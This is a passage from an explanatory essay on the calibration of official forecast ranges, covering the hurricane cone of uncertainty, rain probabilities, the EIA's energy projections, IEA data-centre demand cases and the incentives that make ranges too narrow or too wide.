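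| Hours ahead | Atlantic radius, 2024 | Atlantic radius, 2026 | Eastern Pacific radius, 2026 | Average Atlantic error, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 26 | 25 | 25 | 20 |
| 24 | 41 | 39 | 37 | 33 |
| 48 | 70 | 62 | 56 | 53 |
| 72 | 102 | 95 | 78 | 85 |
| 96 | 151 | 134 | 106 | 111 |
| 120 | 220 | 200 | 138 | 162 |

The radius of each circle in the cone was originally the average track error over ten years. In 2007 the National Hurricane Center began sizing the circles to contain two-thirds of its track errors from the previous five years. Every Atlantic storm in a season gets the same circles, so the cone doesn't show when a particular storm is harder to predict than usual.

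The two-thirds figure applies to each circle separately. A storm that follows the forecast path a day late will fall outside its circles without ever leaving the cone. The Center has also found that a storm's whole five-day path stays inside the cone roughly 60–70% of the time.

### The track record

After each storm, the Center's staff work out a "best track", a smoothed record of where it went, and measure every forecast against it. They leave out forecasts for times when the system was no longer a tropical cyclone. The Center therefore decides what counts as the outcome of its own forecasts, but satellite and aircraft observations leave it little room to adjust the track in its own favor. Smoothing can move the recorded position by five or ten miles, which matters for a 12-hour forecast but hardly at all for a five-day one.

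The Center compares its errors with those of a baseline that uses only the storm's current motion and the behavior of past storms. In 2025, the baseline's average error two days ahead was 191 nautical miles and the Center's was 53, so the Center's skill was (191 − 53)/191, or 72%. At five days its skill was 63%.

Track errors in 2025 were 5% to 14% smaller than the average of the previous five years at every horizon. Cangialosi and colleagues estimate that errors have fallen over the past couple of decades by about 75% for forecasts one to three days ahead, and by 60–70% for four and five days. The Center has a yearly target under a 1993 law on government performance. In 2025 the average two-day error was 53.4 nautical miles, slightly above the target of 52.

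The 2025 verification covers average errors but not the share of storm positions that fell inside the circles, so that share has to be estimated. The circles used in 2025 would have held two-thirds of the errors of 2020–24. If errors scatter like a two-dimensional bell curve with spread s, a circle of radius R holds a share 1 − exp(−R²/2s²) of them. Reducing s by 5% to 14% raises the share from 67% to between 70% and 78%, so the 2025 cone was probably a little too wide. A band based on past errors will tend to be too wide whenever forecasts are improving. The 2024 cone was probably too wide as well, since track forecasts set accuracy records at every horizon that year (Cangialosi and Martinez 2025, *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report 2024 Hurricane Season*).

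The 2025 five-day forecasts placed storms on average 120 nautical miles too far to the east-northeast, compared with a bias of 11 nautical miles over the previous five years. People west-southwest of the forecast track were therefore in more danger than a circle centered on the forecast position implied. The bias may be due to chance, since there were only 64 five-day forecasts and they came from a few storms.

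In 2025 forecasters also began using AI models in their daily work. The average of Google DeepMind's set of forecasts was more accurate than the official Atlantic track forecast from 12 to 72 hours ahead. At three days its error was 67 nautical miles, against 81 for the official forecast. In the eastern Pacific it was more accurate from two to five days ahead. Local 10 News' *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (September 2026) reported that the model was leading again. If better guidance makes the official forecasts more accurate, the cone will gradually shrink.

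### Sudden strengthening

Wind speed is much harder to forecast than position, especially when a storm strengthens suddenly. Rapid intensification is a rise in a storm's top winds of at least 30 knots (about 35 miles per hour) within 24 hours. The Atlantic had 23 such episodes in 2025, accounting for about 10% of all forecasts. Average wind errors were larger than in the previous five years at every horizon, and 40% to 50% larger at 60 hours and beyond. Five-day wind forecasts were nine knots too low on average.

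Most of the increase in the Center's errors came from a season that was harder to forecast. The baseline's errors grew even more, by up to 90%, and the Center's skill at five days rose from 32% to 46%. In the eastern Pacific, where the storms were easier to forecast, the same forecasters set accuracy records for wind speed two and three days ahead, but they still underestimated how fast Hurricane Erick would strengthen before it hit southern Mexico.

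To score forecasts of rapid intensification, the Center divides hits by the total of hits, misses and false alarms. On storms from 2023 to 2025, the official forecasts scored higher than the models available to forecasters at the time. However, that comparison covers only storms that did intensify rapidly, so it leaves out false alarms about storms that never did.

The Center's best forecasts of 2025 were for Hurricane Melissa. According to Ocean News' *2025 Atlantic Hurricane Season to End with Seasonal Activity Predicted Ranges* (2025), the Center gave Jamaica almost three days' notice of a Category 5 landfall, and its track forecast from four days before was only about 13 miles off. But the cone, the Center's most popular graphic, gives no range for a storm's strength, which forecasters find hardest to predict. It shows the expected strength only as a letter beside each forecast position,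 such as M for a major hurricane.

### What people read into the cone

The cone shows where the center of the storm may go. It doesn't show how large the storm is, or where wind, rain and storm surge (seawater that the wind pushes ashore) will do damage. *Check out the brand-new hurricane ‘cone of uncertainty’ graphics arriving this season* (Henson, 2026) describes the "containment effect", the belief that the cone includes every possible track and every serious danger.

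In 2022, Hurricane Ian veered toward the right-hand edge of the cone and came ashore near Fort Myers, Florida, less than 36 hours after the official track had pointed to the Tampa Bay area. Its surge flooded the coast as far south as Naples, well outside the cone, and the storm killed at least 161 people. The cone forecasts only the position of the storm's center, and by that measure it performed roughly as designed.

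*Misinterpretations of the "Cone of Uncertainty" in Florida* (Broad, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2007) found misreadings of the cone in newspapers, interviews and public comments about the 2004 hurricane season. Evans, Broad and colleagues surveyed 2,847 Florida residents online in 2019 for *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Evaluate Public Comprehension of the "Cone of Uncertainty"*. Of the respondents, 44% thought the graphic showed the storm's size, 48% thought it predicted no damage outside the cone, and 48% thought it showed all possible paths of the storm's center.

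These were true-or-false questions, so guessing would produce about 50% wrong answers. The survey is therefore better evidence that people don't know what the cone means than that half of them firmly believe something false. Only 18% answered all four questions about the cone correctly, though guessing would have given about 6%. The sample was younger and better educated than Florida as a whole, but more educated respondents got fewer answers right on some questions.

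After testing a new version in the 2024 and 2025 seasons, the Center changed its cone map in 2026 to show hurricane and tropical storm warnings for inland areas as well as the coast. The new map also uses one shade for all five days. The old one used a dotted pattern for the later part of the forecast, and 58% of the Florida respondents thought the dots showed the storm at its largest. Florida State University's *FSU study finds new hurricane graphic helps people identify watch areas* describes a test in which the inland version helped people find the areas under a watch but didn't change how much risk they perceived.

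In a second change, which is still experimental, the National Hurricane Center also issued a cone in 2026 meant to hold the storm's center 90% of the time, and it took public comments until the end of November. This cone uses ellipses instead of circles because forecasters make larger errors about a storm's speed than about its direction. Robbie Berg of the Center told Henson that going to 90% makes the cone longer but not much wider. A far wider cone would include many more people each year who came to no harm, which is why the Center had settled on two-thirds as a compromise.

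The ellipses may hold fewer than 90% of outcomes, though. The Center describes the axes of each ellipse as "based on" the 90th percentiles of the speed error and the direction error. If it uses those two percentiles directly, and the two errors are independent and bell-shaped, each half-axis is 1.645 standard deviations long and the ellipse holds 1 − exp(−1.645²/2) of the outcomes, or 74%. The axes would need to be about 30% longer to hold 90%. The Center may already correct for this, and a count of how many 2026 positions fell inside the ellipses would show whether the 90% label is accurate.

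### Rain probabilities

A chance-of-rain forecast is simpler to check than a cone, because there is one probability and the day turns out wet or dry.

*Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) examines about 169,000 forecasts collected from the website of The Weather Channel, a commercial broadcaster, between November 2004 and January 2006. The forecasts covered 42 US locations, from the same day to nine days ahead. Same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated. But when the channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, which it did 4,930 times, it rained only 5.5% of the time. From April to September, same-day forecasts averaged 26%, while it rained 18% of the time.

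The popular explanation for the bias toward rain is that forecasters fear blame. *The weatherman is not a moron* (Curry, 2012) quotes an article by the statistician Nate Silver, who wrote that viewers shrug off a sunny day after a rain forecast but curse the forecaster when unexpected rain ruins a picnic. Bruce Rose, a former vice president of the channel, told Silver that the channel would be in trouble if its forecasts had no bias toward rain.

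Suppose viewers complain 20 times as much about surprise rain as about a false warning. If the chance of rain is p, expected complaints are proportional to 1 − p with a warning and 20p without one. A forecaster therefore minimizes complaints by mentioning rain whenever p is above 1/21, or about 5%. If she thinks 20% is the lowest chance viewers will notice, she will report a 5.5% chance as 20%. A proper score would discourage this. The Brier score, for example, squares the gap between the probability and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none), so when the chance of rain is 5.5%, the expected penalty is 0.052 for publishing 5.5% and 0.073 for publishing 20%.

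Bickel and Kim's data fit this story but don't establish it, and the two researchers suggest a more ordinary cause. The channel's forecasters changed the probabilities only indirectly. They edited a verbal forecast, say from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and software then adjusted the numbers to match. The software counted anything up to 29% as dry, so it seems to have treated all low probabilities as nearly the same. That would explain why the bias was concentrated at the low end. Rose also explained the forecasting process to Bickel and Kim, so both accounts come from him, and both may be true. One way to tell them apart would be to check whether the bias grew on summer weekends, when more people plan picnics.

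There is stronger evidence that the channel shaped its numbers for the audience. It avoided forecasts of 50% because it believed viewers would take them as an admission that it didn't know. Eight days ahead, it gave a 60% chance of rain 4,082 times and a 50% chance 95 times.

A larger comparison, *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011), found less bias toward rain. It covered almost 13 million forecasts from the Weather Service, The Weather Channel and CustomWeather, at 734 stations from late 2008 to late 2010. The channel's one-day-ahead forecasts were about two points too high on average, and its forecasts for three to seven days ahead were too low. The study left out same-day forecasts, where the earlier bias had been largest, so it can't show whether the channel had fixed that bias.

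The Weather Service, by contrast, tended to give chances of rain that were too low. Its three-day forecasts in the warm season averaged 16%, but it rained 22% of the time. Part of this gap comes from its website, which usually left out chances below 20%, and the researchers counted each blank as zero. The Weather Service still had more skill than the channel in most comparisons, including in the Northeast, where the two forecast the same hours. *Verification of Public Weather Forecasts Available Via the Media* (Brooks, Witt and Eilts, 1997), an earlier study of Oklahoma City, found no clear best forecaster.

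The Hurricane Center's probabilities that disturbed weather will become a tropical cyclone also tend to be too low. Cangialosi and colleagues found the two-day probabilities well calibrated over 2023–25, but at seven days storms formed more often than most of the Atlantic forecasts implied. A storm that forms without warning presumably hurts the Center's reputation more than a false alarm does, so blame alone doesn't determine whether a forecaster's probabilities are too high or too low.

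### Why weather is easier

Weather forecasters can learn from far more outcomes than central bankers can. The Atlantic circles for 2025 were based on 1,824 errors at 12 hours and 531 at five days, while the Federal Reserve's band is based on about 20 yearly outcomes. These numbers overstate the difference, because the Center's forecasts for one storm overlap and often go wrong together. The 240 Atlantic forecasts of 2025 covered only 13 storms. Still, 13 storms in one season is more than the 10 annual outcomes a central bank gets in a decade, and forecasters see each result within days.

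Weather forecasters' lessons also stay true for longer. The Center's baseline for Atlantic tracks still uses storms from 1931 to 2004, because the physics of how hurricanes move has not changed. Few economists would trust an inflation forecast fitted to those years and never updated. A forecast also cannot change a storm, whereas it can change the course of an economy or an epidemic.

The Center also regularly publishes its forecast errors, using the same format for bad seasons as for good ones. Its verification reports go back to 1968 (National Hurricane Center, 2025), and its *Official error trends* covers track errors from 1970.

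These conditions make calibration possible, but forecasters also have to use the feedback. The Weather Channel's forecasts for seven to nine days ahead came from computers, with almost no human editing. They had plenty of outcomes, quick results and the same physics, but they were badly calibrated. Whatever the nine-day forecast, it rained between 12% and 32% of the time, yet the channel often published 0% or 60%. At eight and nine days, assuming the usual frequency of rain every day would have been more accurate than using the forecasts. Bickel and Kim point out that a long lead time doesn't excuse poor calibration, because a forecaster who knows less can move her probabilities closer to that frequency.

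The National Hurricane Center was more cautious about forecasting further ahead. It says it started making four- and five-day forecasts in 2001 but didn't publish them until 2003. It has made six- and seven-day forecasts since 2018 without releasing them.

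## The US government's long-range energy projections

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency of the Department of Energy, projects the country's energy production, consumption and prices up to 25 years ahead in its *Annual Energy Outlook*. For many quantities it publishes a high and a low figure but not the probability that the outcome will fall between them, so the range can't be checked for calibration. Researchers have measured how often outcomes did fall inside these ranges, and over one twelve-year period they did so about one time in seven.

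### Eleven versions of 2050

EIA runs one computer model of the US energy system many times with different assumptions. The central run, long called the Reference case, assumes that current laws stay in force and policies with end dates expire on schedule. Side cases change only one assumption or a few related ones.

EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) has ten side cases. Two assume the economy grows 2.2% or 1.2% a year instead of 1.7%. Two others assume that the oil and gas from each shale well, the undiscovered resources in Alaska and offshore, and the pace of technical improvement are 50% higher or lower. Others drop federal emissions rules, change the cost of wind and solar power, or assume that data centers use much more electricity. Earlier editions also had high and low oil price cases, which the 2026 edition does not list.

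Most of the cases project natural gas production of 133 to 151 billion cubic feet a day in 2050, up from 107 in 2025. The two oil and gas supply cases project 82 and 174.

### Why the spread is not a prediction interval

The gap between the highest and lowest cases depends on what EIA's staff chose to vary. In *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017) found that this gap changed greatly from one edition to the next and tended to grow with the number of cases.

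Changing one assumption at a time also makes the spread too narrow. Suppose gas production depended on four independent influences, each typically moving it by 5%. Together they would typically move it by 5% × √4, or 10%. Two side cases that moved only one influence up and down by its typical amount would span ±5% and contain 38% of outcomes if the errors followed a bell curve. With nine influences, they would contain 26%. Influences that no side case varies, such as a pandemic, make the problem worse.

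Readers treat the spread across the cases as a forecast range anyway, partly because someone planning a power plant needs a range and no other is available. EIA's wording also encourages this. The 2017 edition said that "EIA addresses the uncertainty inherent in energy projections by developing side cases". The press release for the 2026 edition (EIA 2026) quotes the agency's administrator calling the report "not a set of predictions", but it also says that electricity demand "is projected to grow" by 0.9% to 1.6% a year across the cases. The American Public Power Association, a trade body, reported that the agency "is projecting" growth at that rate.

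### What the agency's own reviews found

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) has long compared its old projections with outcomes. In its *AEO Retrospective Review* of projections up to 2011, the average error was 33% for inflation-adjusted oil prices and 31% for inflation-adjusted gas prices, compared with 7.5% for gas consumption, 6.2% for crude oil production and 5.2% for petroleum consumption.

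Averages across all horizons hide how errors grow with the horizon. Kaack and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the errors at each horizon for the 1982–2016 editions. Horizons count from the year before publication, so "2 years" means the year after an edition came out. For prices, the table shows the factor by which a one-standard-deviation error multiplies or divides the projection.

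| Quantity | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity sales | 2.3% | 4.4% | 8.0% |
| Total energy consumption | 2.8% | 5.1% | 9.8% |
| Natural gas production | 6.1% | 10.4% | 12.9% |
| Crude oil production | 8.6% | 13.6% | 14.4% |
| Coal consumption | 6.2% | 12.3% | 19.0% |
| Natural gas price | × or ÷ 1.4 | × or ÷ 1.8 | × or ÷ 2.2 |
| Oil price | × or ÷ 1.4 | × or ÷ 1.8 | × or ÷ 2.6 |

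Most of EIA's 2026 cases have gas production in 2050 within about 6% of 142 billion cubic feet a day, which is about EIA's typical error in projecting gas production two years ahead. Most have crude oil production between 12.4 and 12.7 million barrels a day in 2050. That spread of ±1.2% is smaller than EIA's typical error of 1.6% in estimating oil production for the year that had just ended. The cases agree because they make the same assumptions about geology. The two supply cases, which make different assumptions, give 6.4 and 18.7 million barrels a day.

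Some errors were consistently in the same direction. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective Review, 2014* reports that 93% of the projections it covers overestimated energy intensity, the energy used per dollar of economic output. According to EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026), new laws have usually cut energy use, but the Reference case assumes there won't be any. The projections also underestimated wind and solar power because Congress repeatedly extended tax credits that the model assumed would expire.

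Other errors changed direction. Only 24% of the gas price projections in the 2011 review were too high. Then cheap shale gas arrived, and in the latest review the projections were generally too high. Kaack and colleagues found that correcting the Reference case for its past bias would not have improved its projections for 16 of 18 quantities.

### Building a range from past errors

Kaack and colleagues wanted to know whether a simple range based on past errors would beat the scenarios. The idea resembles the Federal Reserve's error-based band. They kept EIA's Reference case as the center and took the errors that earlier editions had made at the same horizon. They tried four ways of turning a record into a probability distribution:

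- the past errors as they stood
- the same errors, shifted so that the median error was zero
- a bell curve centered on the Reference case, with the spread of the past errors
- a bell curve whose spread came from how much the quantity itself had changed over the same number of years, which needs no forecasting record

For prices they used the logarithm of the ratio between projection and outcome, because a price can triple but can't fall by 200%.

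They built the distributions from data for 1985–2002 and tested them on the 2003–2014 editions, leaving out 2009. They scored the distributions with the continuous ranked probability score, which the weighted interval score approximates. If F(x) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most x, the score is the integral of F(x)² below the actual outcome plus the integral of (F(x) − 1)² above it. Lower is better, and for a forecast of a single number the score is the size of the error.

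The scenarios have no probabilities, so Kaack and colleagues assigned their own. They gave the Reference case, the highest case and the lowest case a probability of one third each. They also tried a more generous version, a bell curve whose standard deviation was the distance from the Reference case to the farthest scenario.

On average, the scenario range contained 13.7% of outcomes two to nine years ahead. The bell curve based on past errors scored better than the three-point version for all 18 quantities. It ranked first among the four methods for nine quantities and second for five more. The best method for each quantity clearly beat even the generous version, except for petroleum consumption.

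The statistical confidence in these results is probably overstated. The test treated neighboring editions as independent, although some errors, especially for coal prices, persisted for years, and at nine years ahead there were only five projections per quantity. But no plausible correction would make the scenarios' 13.7% coverage adequate. The study gives a coverage figure only for the scenarios, so it doesn't show how often the error-based ranges held. The test was a reasonably hard one for the error-based method, since the shale boom and the 2008 recession both came after 2002.

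Kaack and colleagues also found that a forecast of no change was more accurate than the Reference case for 10 of the 18 quantities. They attribute this partly to a decade in which many long-standing trends flattened.

A normal distribution may still understate the chance of extreme errors. *Quantifying the credibility of energy projections from trends in past data* (Shlyakhter, Kammen and colleagues, 1994) analyzed forecast errors for over 170 energy-producing and energy-consuming sectors of the US economy. Extreme errors occurred more often than a normal distribution implies, and triangular distributions did even worse because they assign outliers zero probability. Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, describes a 1972 forecast that the country would use 201 exajoules of energy in 2000. The country actually used 105. The forecast assumed growth of 3.6% a year, but the actual rate works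 out at about 1.2%.

Both findings can be true, because a bell curve can have the best average score over eleven editions, which contain few extreme outcomes, and still understate the chance of an extreme one. The bell curve is the better choice for ordinary planning, but it isn't reliable for estimating the worst 1% of outcomes.

### Natural gas, from forecast to outcome

In 2015 EIA projected how much electricity gas-fired plants would generate. The first row of the table, from EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022), shows how far that projection was from actual generation. A negative figure means the projection was too low.

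| Edition | For 2018 | For 2019 | For 2020 | For 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | −20.7% | −27.8% | −31.3% | −29.1% |
| 2016 | −12.3% | −20.2% | −26.0% | −26.1% |
| 2017 | −5.6% | −16.6% | −24.0% | −23.7% |
| 2018 | −9.5% | −10.6% | −15.5% | −12.4% |
| 2019 | −2.0% | −7.7% | −5.3% | −0.7% |
| 2020 | | −1.7% | −4.4% | +4.0% |

The 2015 edition's projection of electricity generation from gas plants was 14% too low for 2015 itself and 31% too low for 2020. Each edition started from the latest data and then fell behind again, much as the COVID-19 models did when cases were rising. The projections took about four years to catch up.

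EIA attributes the errors to shale drillers' rapid productivity gains, which made gas cheap, and to the early closure of coal plants. Gas production also grew faster than projected, in some years faster than in the High Oil and Gas Supply case, which modeled unusually successful drilling. For crude oil, EIA says the outcome generally fell between the high and low supply cases.

Ranges based on past errors would have been wider than the spread of scenarios. At five years, the standard deviation for gas production is 10.4%, so a 90% band extends 1.645 times that, or 17.1%, in either direction. EIA measures errors relative to the outcome, so a projection of 100 gives a band from 100/1.171 to 100/0.829, or 85 to 121. For the gas price, the standard deviation at five years is 0.608 in logarithms, so a projection of $4 per thousand cubic feet gives a 90% band from about $1.50 to $10.90. EIA's record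 doesn't support anything much narrower, even if the spread of scenarios looks more useful to a planner.

### The reply that a current-law case is not a forecast

The US Energy Information Administration says its projections are "not statements of what will happen" but of what could happen under stated assumptions. In 2026 it renamed the Reference case the "Counterfactual Baseline" and warned that this case "should not be regarded as the most likely of the cases."

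The answer is fair for wind, solar and energy intensity. A lawmaker deciding whether to extend a tax credit needs to know what happens if it expires, so EIA has to project that case rather than guess how Congress will vote. If Congress then extends the credit, the projection hasn't failed.

The defense that EIA's projections assume unchanged law is much weaker for natural gas. That assumption doesn't explain why EIA underestimated how much gas a shale well would yield. Laws also rarely change much within a year, so the first year or two of each projection are a fair test of the model. By that test, the 2015 edition did badly on gas-fired power.

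For longer horizons, someone could separate the two sources of error by rerunning an old edition with the laws, economic growth and oil prices that followed, as Bank of England staff did with their conditional projections. Outsiders could try this for recent editions because EIA's model is open source.

A range based on past errors doesn't need to be rerun when laws change, because those errors already include the effects of past changes in law. Kaack and colleagues recommended that EIA publish the standard deviation of its errors in its reviews. The latest review instead moves from tables of percentage errors toward charts of trends, which are less useful to readers who want a figure for the error. But EIA also released data for most of its cases since 2005, which makes it much easier to count how often outcomes fell between the high and low cases.

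The new name makes EIA's projections harder to score. EIA has said that its central case isn't the most likely one, but it hasn't said which case is. Anyone scoring the projections must now choose which case to treat as the forecast, and EIA can always say that they chose the wrong one.

### Electricity for data centers

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises 32 member governments, uses the same approach to project data centers' electricity use, which has a far shorter history. Its April 2025 report estimated that the world's data centers used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, about 1.5% of all electricity use. Its Base Case projects 945 terawatt-hours by 2030. For 2035, the IEA's *Energy demand from AI* sets out three alternatives to the Base Case, including one called Lift-Off. The Base Case figure for 2035 below is calculated from the IEA's statement that Lift-Off is about 45%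 higher.

| Case | Main assumption | Use in 2035 (terawatt-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | Faster adoption of AI, fewer supply bottlenecks | over 1,700 |
| Base | Industry projections for server shipments, allowing for supply limits | about 1,200 |
| High Efficiency | Same demand for services, more efficient equipment and software | about 970 |
| Headwinds | Slower adoption of AI, local bottlenecks | about 700 |

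The IEA gives no probability for its range of 700 to 1,700. If outcomes are equally likely to fall above or below the range, the chance of demand above 1,700 is 5% for a 90% range and 25% for a 50% range. A grid planner might want to order far more equipment in the second case. The probability also affects the score. If use turned out to be 2,000, the interval score would be 1,000 + 4 × 300 = 2,200 for a 50% range and 1,000 + 20 × 300 = 7,000 for a 90% range.

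The ends of the range are not true extremes either. Lift-Off and Headwinds each change several assumptions together, which makes them more realistic than most of EIA's side cases, but no case combines slow adoption with high efficiency. Reducing the Headwinds figure by the efficiency saving of about 15% would give roughly 600.

In April 2026 the IEA reported that data centre electricity use had grown 17% in 2025, to 485 terawatt-hours, in line with its projections. It raised its Base Case for 2030 slightly, to 950 terawatt-hours. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* says that bottlenecks are "reducing the likelihood" of more aggressive scenarios in the near term, and that demand after 2030 could be higher still. So the agency evidently has a view of how likely its cases are, but it published only the direction in which that view had changed. *The IEA Weighs in*,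 by a peer reviewer of the 2025 report, calls the near-term scaling back of the Lift-Off case the only significant revision. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the IEA still expected demand to roughly double by 2030.

One good year is encouraging but is weak evidence about the range, because the cases had hardly had time to diverge. The IEA also acknowledges substantial uncertainty about how much electricity data centers use today, so anyone checking its projection in 2035 will be comparing it with another IEA estimate.

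## Why institutions publish ranges that are too narrow or too wide

The five records together don't fit the common suspicion that official ranges are too narrow because a narrow range makes the publisher look competent. The inflation misses of 2022 and the energy scenarios are consistent with it.

| Forecaster and quantity | Horizon | Source of the width | Coverage found | Who checks it | Influence on the outcome |
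|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England, inflation | Up to 3 years | Past errors, which the committee adjusted | 82% inside the central 50% band two years ahead, up to 2005; misses of up to 8 points in 2022 | Outside economists and Bank staff, though the staff's 2026 review skipped the ranges | Strong, through interest rates |
| Federal Reserve, economic projections | Up to 3 years | Six forecasters' errors over 20 years, unadjusted | 55–85% of 1996–2015 errors inside a 68% band | Federal Reserve staff and outside economists | Strong, through interest rates |
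| US COVID-19 hub, deaths | 1–4 weeks | Median of the teams' ranges | 90% inside the 95% range | Hub researchers | Some, through behavior and policy |
| US COVID-19 hub, cases | 1–4 weeks | Median of the teams' ranges | Under 50% inside the 95% range as waves began | Hub researchers and CDC | Some, through behavior and policy |
| National Hurricane Center, storm track | 12 hours to 5 days | Errors of the past five seasons | An estimated 70–78% in 2025, inside circles meant to hold 67% | The Center, every year | None |
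| US Energy Information Administration | Up to 25 years | Changes to one or a few assumptions | 13.7% two to nine years ahead, with no stated probability | The agency for the central case, outside researchers for the range | Slight, through legislation |

The Bank of England's early fan charts and the 2025 hurricane cone were too wide. The Federal Reserve's bands were about right on average, although the test used the same errors that set their width. The COVID-19 case forecasts and the energy scenarios were too narrow.

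*Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* (2011) makes the Bank look even more cautious. It compares the Bank's forecasts of RPIX inflation with the distribution of past inflation, which takes no account of current conditions. Three quarters ahead, only 30% of the Bank's forecasts were sharper (narrower) than that distribution.

The wide ranges differ from the narrow ones mostly in how their width was set. The two central banks and the Hurricane Center started from past errors, either their own or those of similar forecasters. Most epidemic teams and the energy agency started from models and assumptions. The flu baseline is one exception, because it took its ranges from past weekly changes and its 95% ranges still held only 64% of national outcomes in 2022–23.

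### Narrow ranges that nobody wanted

A range can be too narrow even when the publisher tries to get it right, and one cause is a short record of errors. Suppose a publisher's errors follow a bell curve centered on zero, and it multiplies the typical size of its past errors by 1.645 to get a 90% range. With 20 independent past errors, such ranges contain 88% of outcomes. This falls to 87% with ten errors and 84% with five.

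Setting a range from a short record of past errors does modest harm by itself. The harm is much greater when the record covers a calm period. The Bank of England's two-year-ahead forecast errors were far smaller in the decade after 1995 than over the longer record since 1985. If errors had returned to their size in the longer record, a 90% range based on the calm decade would have contained about 45% of outcomes.

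Ranges from a model can leave out the chance that the model is wrong. Norway's central bank, for example, simulates its economic model many times, with random shocks like those of the past, and draws a fan from the results. Reifschneider and Tulip's *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors* describes two opposite flaws in this method. Economists build the model with hindsight, so it fits the past better than any forecast made at the time could have, and its ranges come out too narrow. The method also ignores what forecasters know that isn't in the model, which makes the ranges too wide. In some cases the two flaws roughly cancel, and the model's ranges are close to those based on past forecasting errors.

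A range can also be too narrow because the forecaster checks assumptions one at a time and misses the effect of several failing together. Suppose an inflation forecast rests on assumed paths for oil prices, the exchange rate, interest rates and government spending, and a typical error in each moves inflation by half a point. If the four errors are independent, their combined effect is typically one point. If a war makes all four push inflation in the same direction, it is two points.

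These causes have their effect during upheavals, when the worst misses in the five records occurred. They would operate even if an institution's staff had no interest in looking clever. An argument from incentives has to rest on something these causes don't explain, such as forecasts that err in the same direction year after year, or ranges that are too narrow even in ordinary times.

### What readers reward

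The simplest incentive to publish narrow ranges comes from readers. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995), Yaniv and Foster asked people to rank estimates of unknown quantities. One question was how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987, and the estimates were 140 to 150 and 50 to 300. Even when told that the right answer was 159, 90% of people preferred the narrow range, which had missed.

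Their explanation is that people want an estimate to be informative as well as accurate, and will accept some error to get a useful answer. A listener can tell at once that "140 to 150" is informative but learns much later, if ever, whether it was right. A forecaster who cares about her audience's first reaction will therefore narrow her range.

Preferring the narrow range is more reasonable than it sounds. Its midpoint was 14 away from the truth, while the wide range's was 16 away. If both had been 90% ranges, the interval score would also have favored the narrow one, at 10 + 20 × 9 = 190 against 250 (lower is better). The wide range scores better only if the stated probability is above about 92%. Neither range came with a probability, so people couldn't tell how badly the narrow one had failed. Readers of a scenario spread without a probability have the same problem when a result falls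 outside it.

Individuals also tend to give ranges that are too narrow. In *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997), 43 people gave 95% ranges for 42 quantities, such as the height of Mount Everest. Their ranges contained the answer 43% of the time, and the median participant would have had to make them 17 times as wide to reach 95%. Another group answered as if a friend had asked in casual conversation, with whatever precision felt comfortable. Their ranges were about equally wide, so asking for 95% had almost no effect. People seem to use the width of a range to signal roughly how far off they might be, and in these studies the typical error was about as large as the range.

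People don't always prefer narrow ranges. When *Wide of the Mark* asked people about chance events with known probabilities, they gave distributions that were too wide. Ranges in general-knowledge tests may be too narrow more because people don't realize how little they know than because they prefer precision.

An institution also has a record of its own errors to consult, which the students answering trivia questions did not. If it sets its ranges mechanically from that record, as the Federal Reserve does, the people who might feel this pull don't decide how wide the ranges are.

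### Reputation and contests

Economists have mostly studied how incentives affect a forecaster's single best guess. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, start from an honest forecaster who combines what everyone already believes with her own private evidence. If everyone expects the economy to grow by m, her evidence points to s, and the two have precisions ν and τ (precision is one divided by the variance), her honest forecast is

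h = (τs + νm)/(τ + ν)

Suppose everyone expects 2%, her evidence points to 4%, and the two are equally precise. Her honest forecast is 3%.

Now suppose employers judge her talent by inferring her evidence from her forecast and comparing that evidence with the outcome. She wants them to think her evidence was close to the outcome. Her best guess of the outcome is 3%, so she wants to look like someone whose evidence pointed to 3%. Such a person would forecast 2.5%, so concern for her reputation leads her to forecast 2.5% too, which is closer to the crowd's forecast than her best guess is.

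Shading forecasts toward the crowd to look skilled can't work for long, because employers learn to expect it. In the model's equilibrium, forecasts are no longer biased toward the crowd, but the forecaster's desire to look skilled still makes them less informative than honest forecasts would be.

In a contest that rewards only the most accurate forecaster, the incentive reverses. A forecaster who turns out to be right shares the prize with fewer others if her forecast was far from the consensus. She therefore puts more weight on her own evidence and forecasts more than 3%. Studies that Ottaviani and Sørensen cite support the contest version, because high forecasts tended to be too high. *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior* reports a related pattern in both the euro area and the United States, where individual forecasters revise their predictions too much and the average forecast moves too little.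 Both findings would also appear if forecasters simply trusted their own information too much.

*Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) shows that competition for publicity can lead forecasters who agree to publish different forecasts. In its model, a forecaster's pay depends on her accuracy and on the publicity she earns by being exactly right, which she splits with everyone who made the same forecast. Suppose only publicity matters, and 50 forecasters agree that growth has a 40% chance of being 2% and a 20% chance of being 3%. If all 50 forecast 2%, each expects 0.4/50, or 0.8%, of the prize, while the first to switch to 3% would expect 20% of it. Forecasters switch until 20 of them forecast 2% and ten forecast 3%, when each expects 2% of the prize. The spread of published forecasts then exactly matches the probability distribution they all believe.

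One study grouped 1,197 forecasts of US economic growth, made by 129 firms and covering 1976 to 1995, by type of employer. Independent consultants, who gain most from publicity, were on average 0.82 percentage points away from the consensus. Industrial companies, which use forecasts for their own planning, were 0.37 points away. The type of employer explained about 10% of the variation in how far forecasts strayed. The consensus beat all but one of the 38 firms with long records, so most of the firms that strayed from it lost accuracy.

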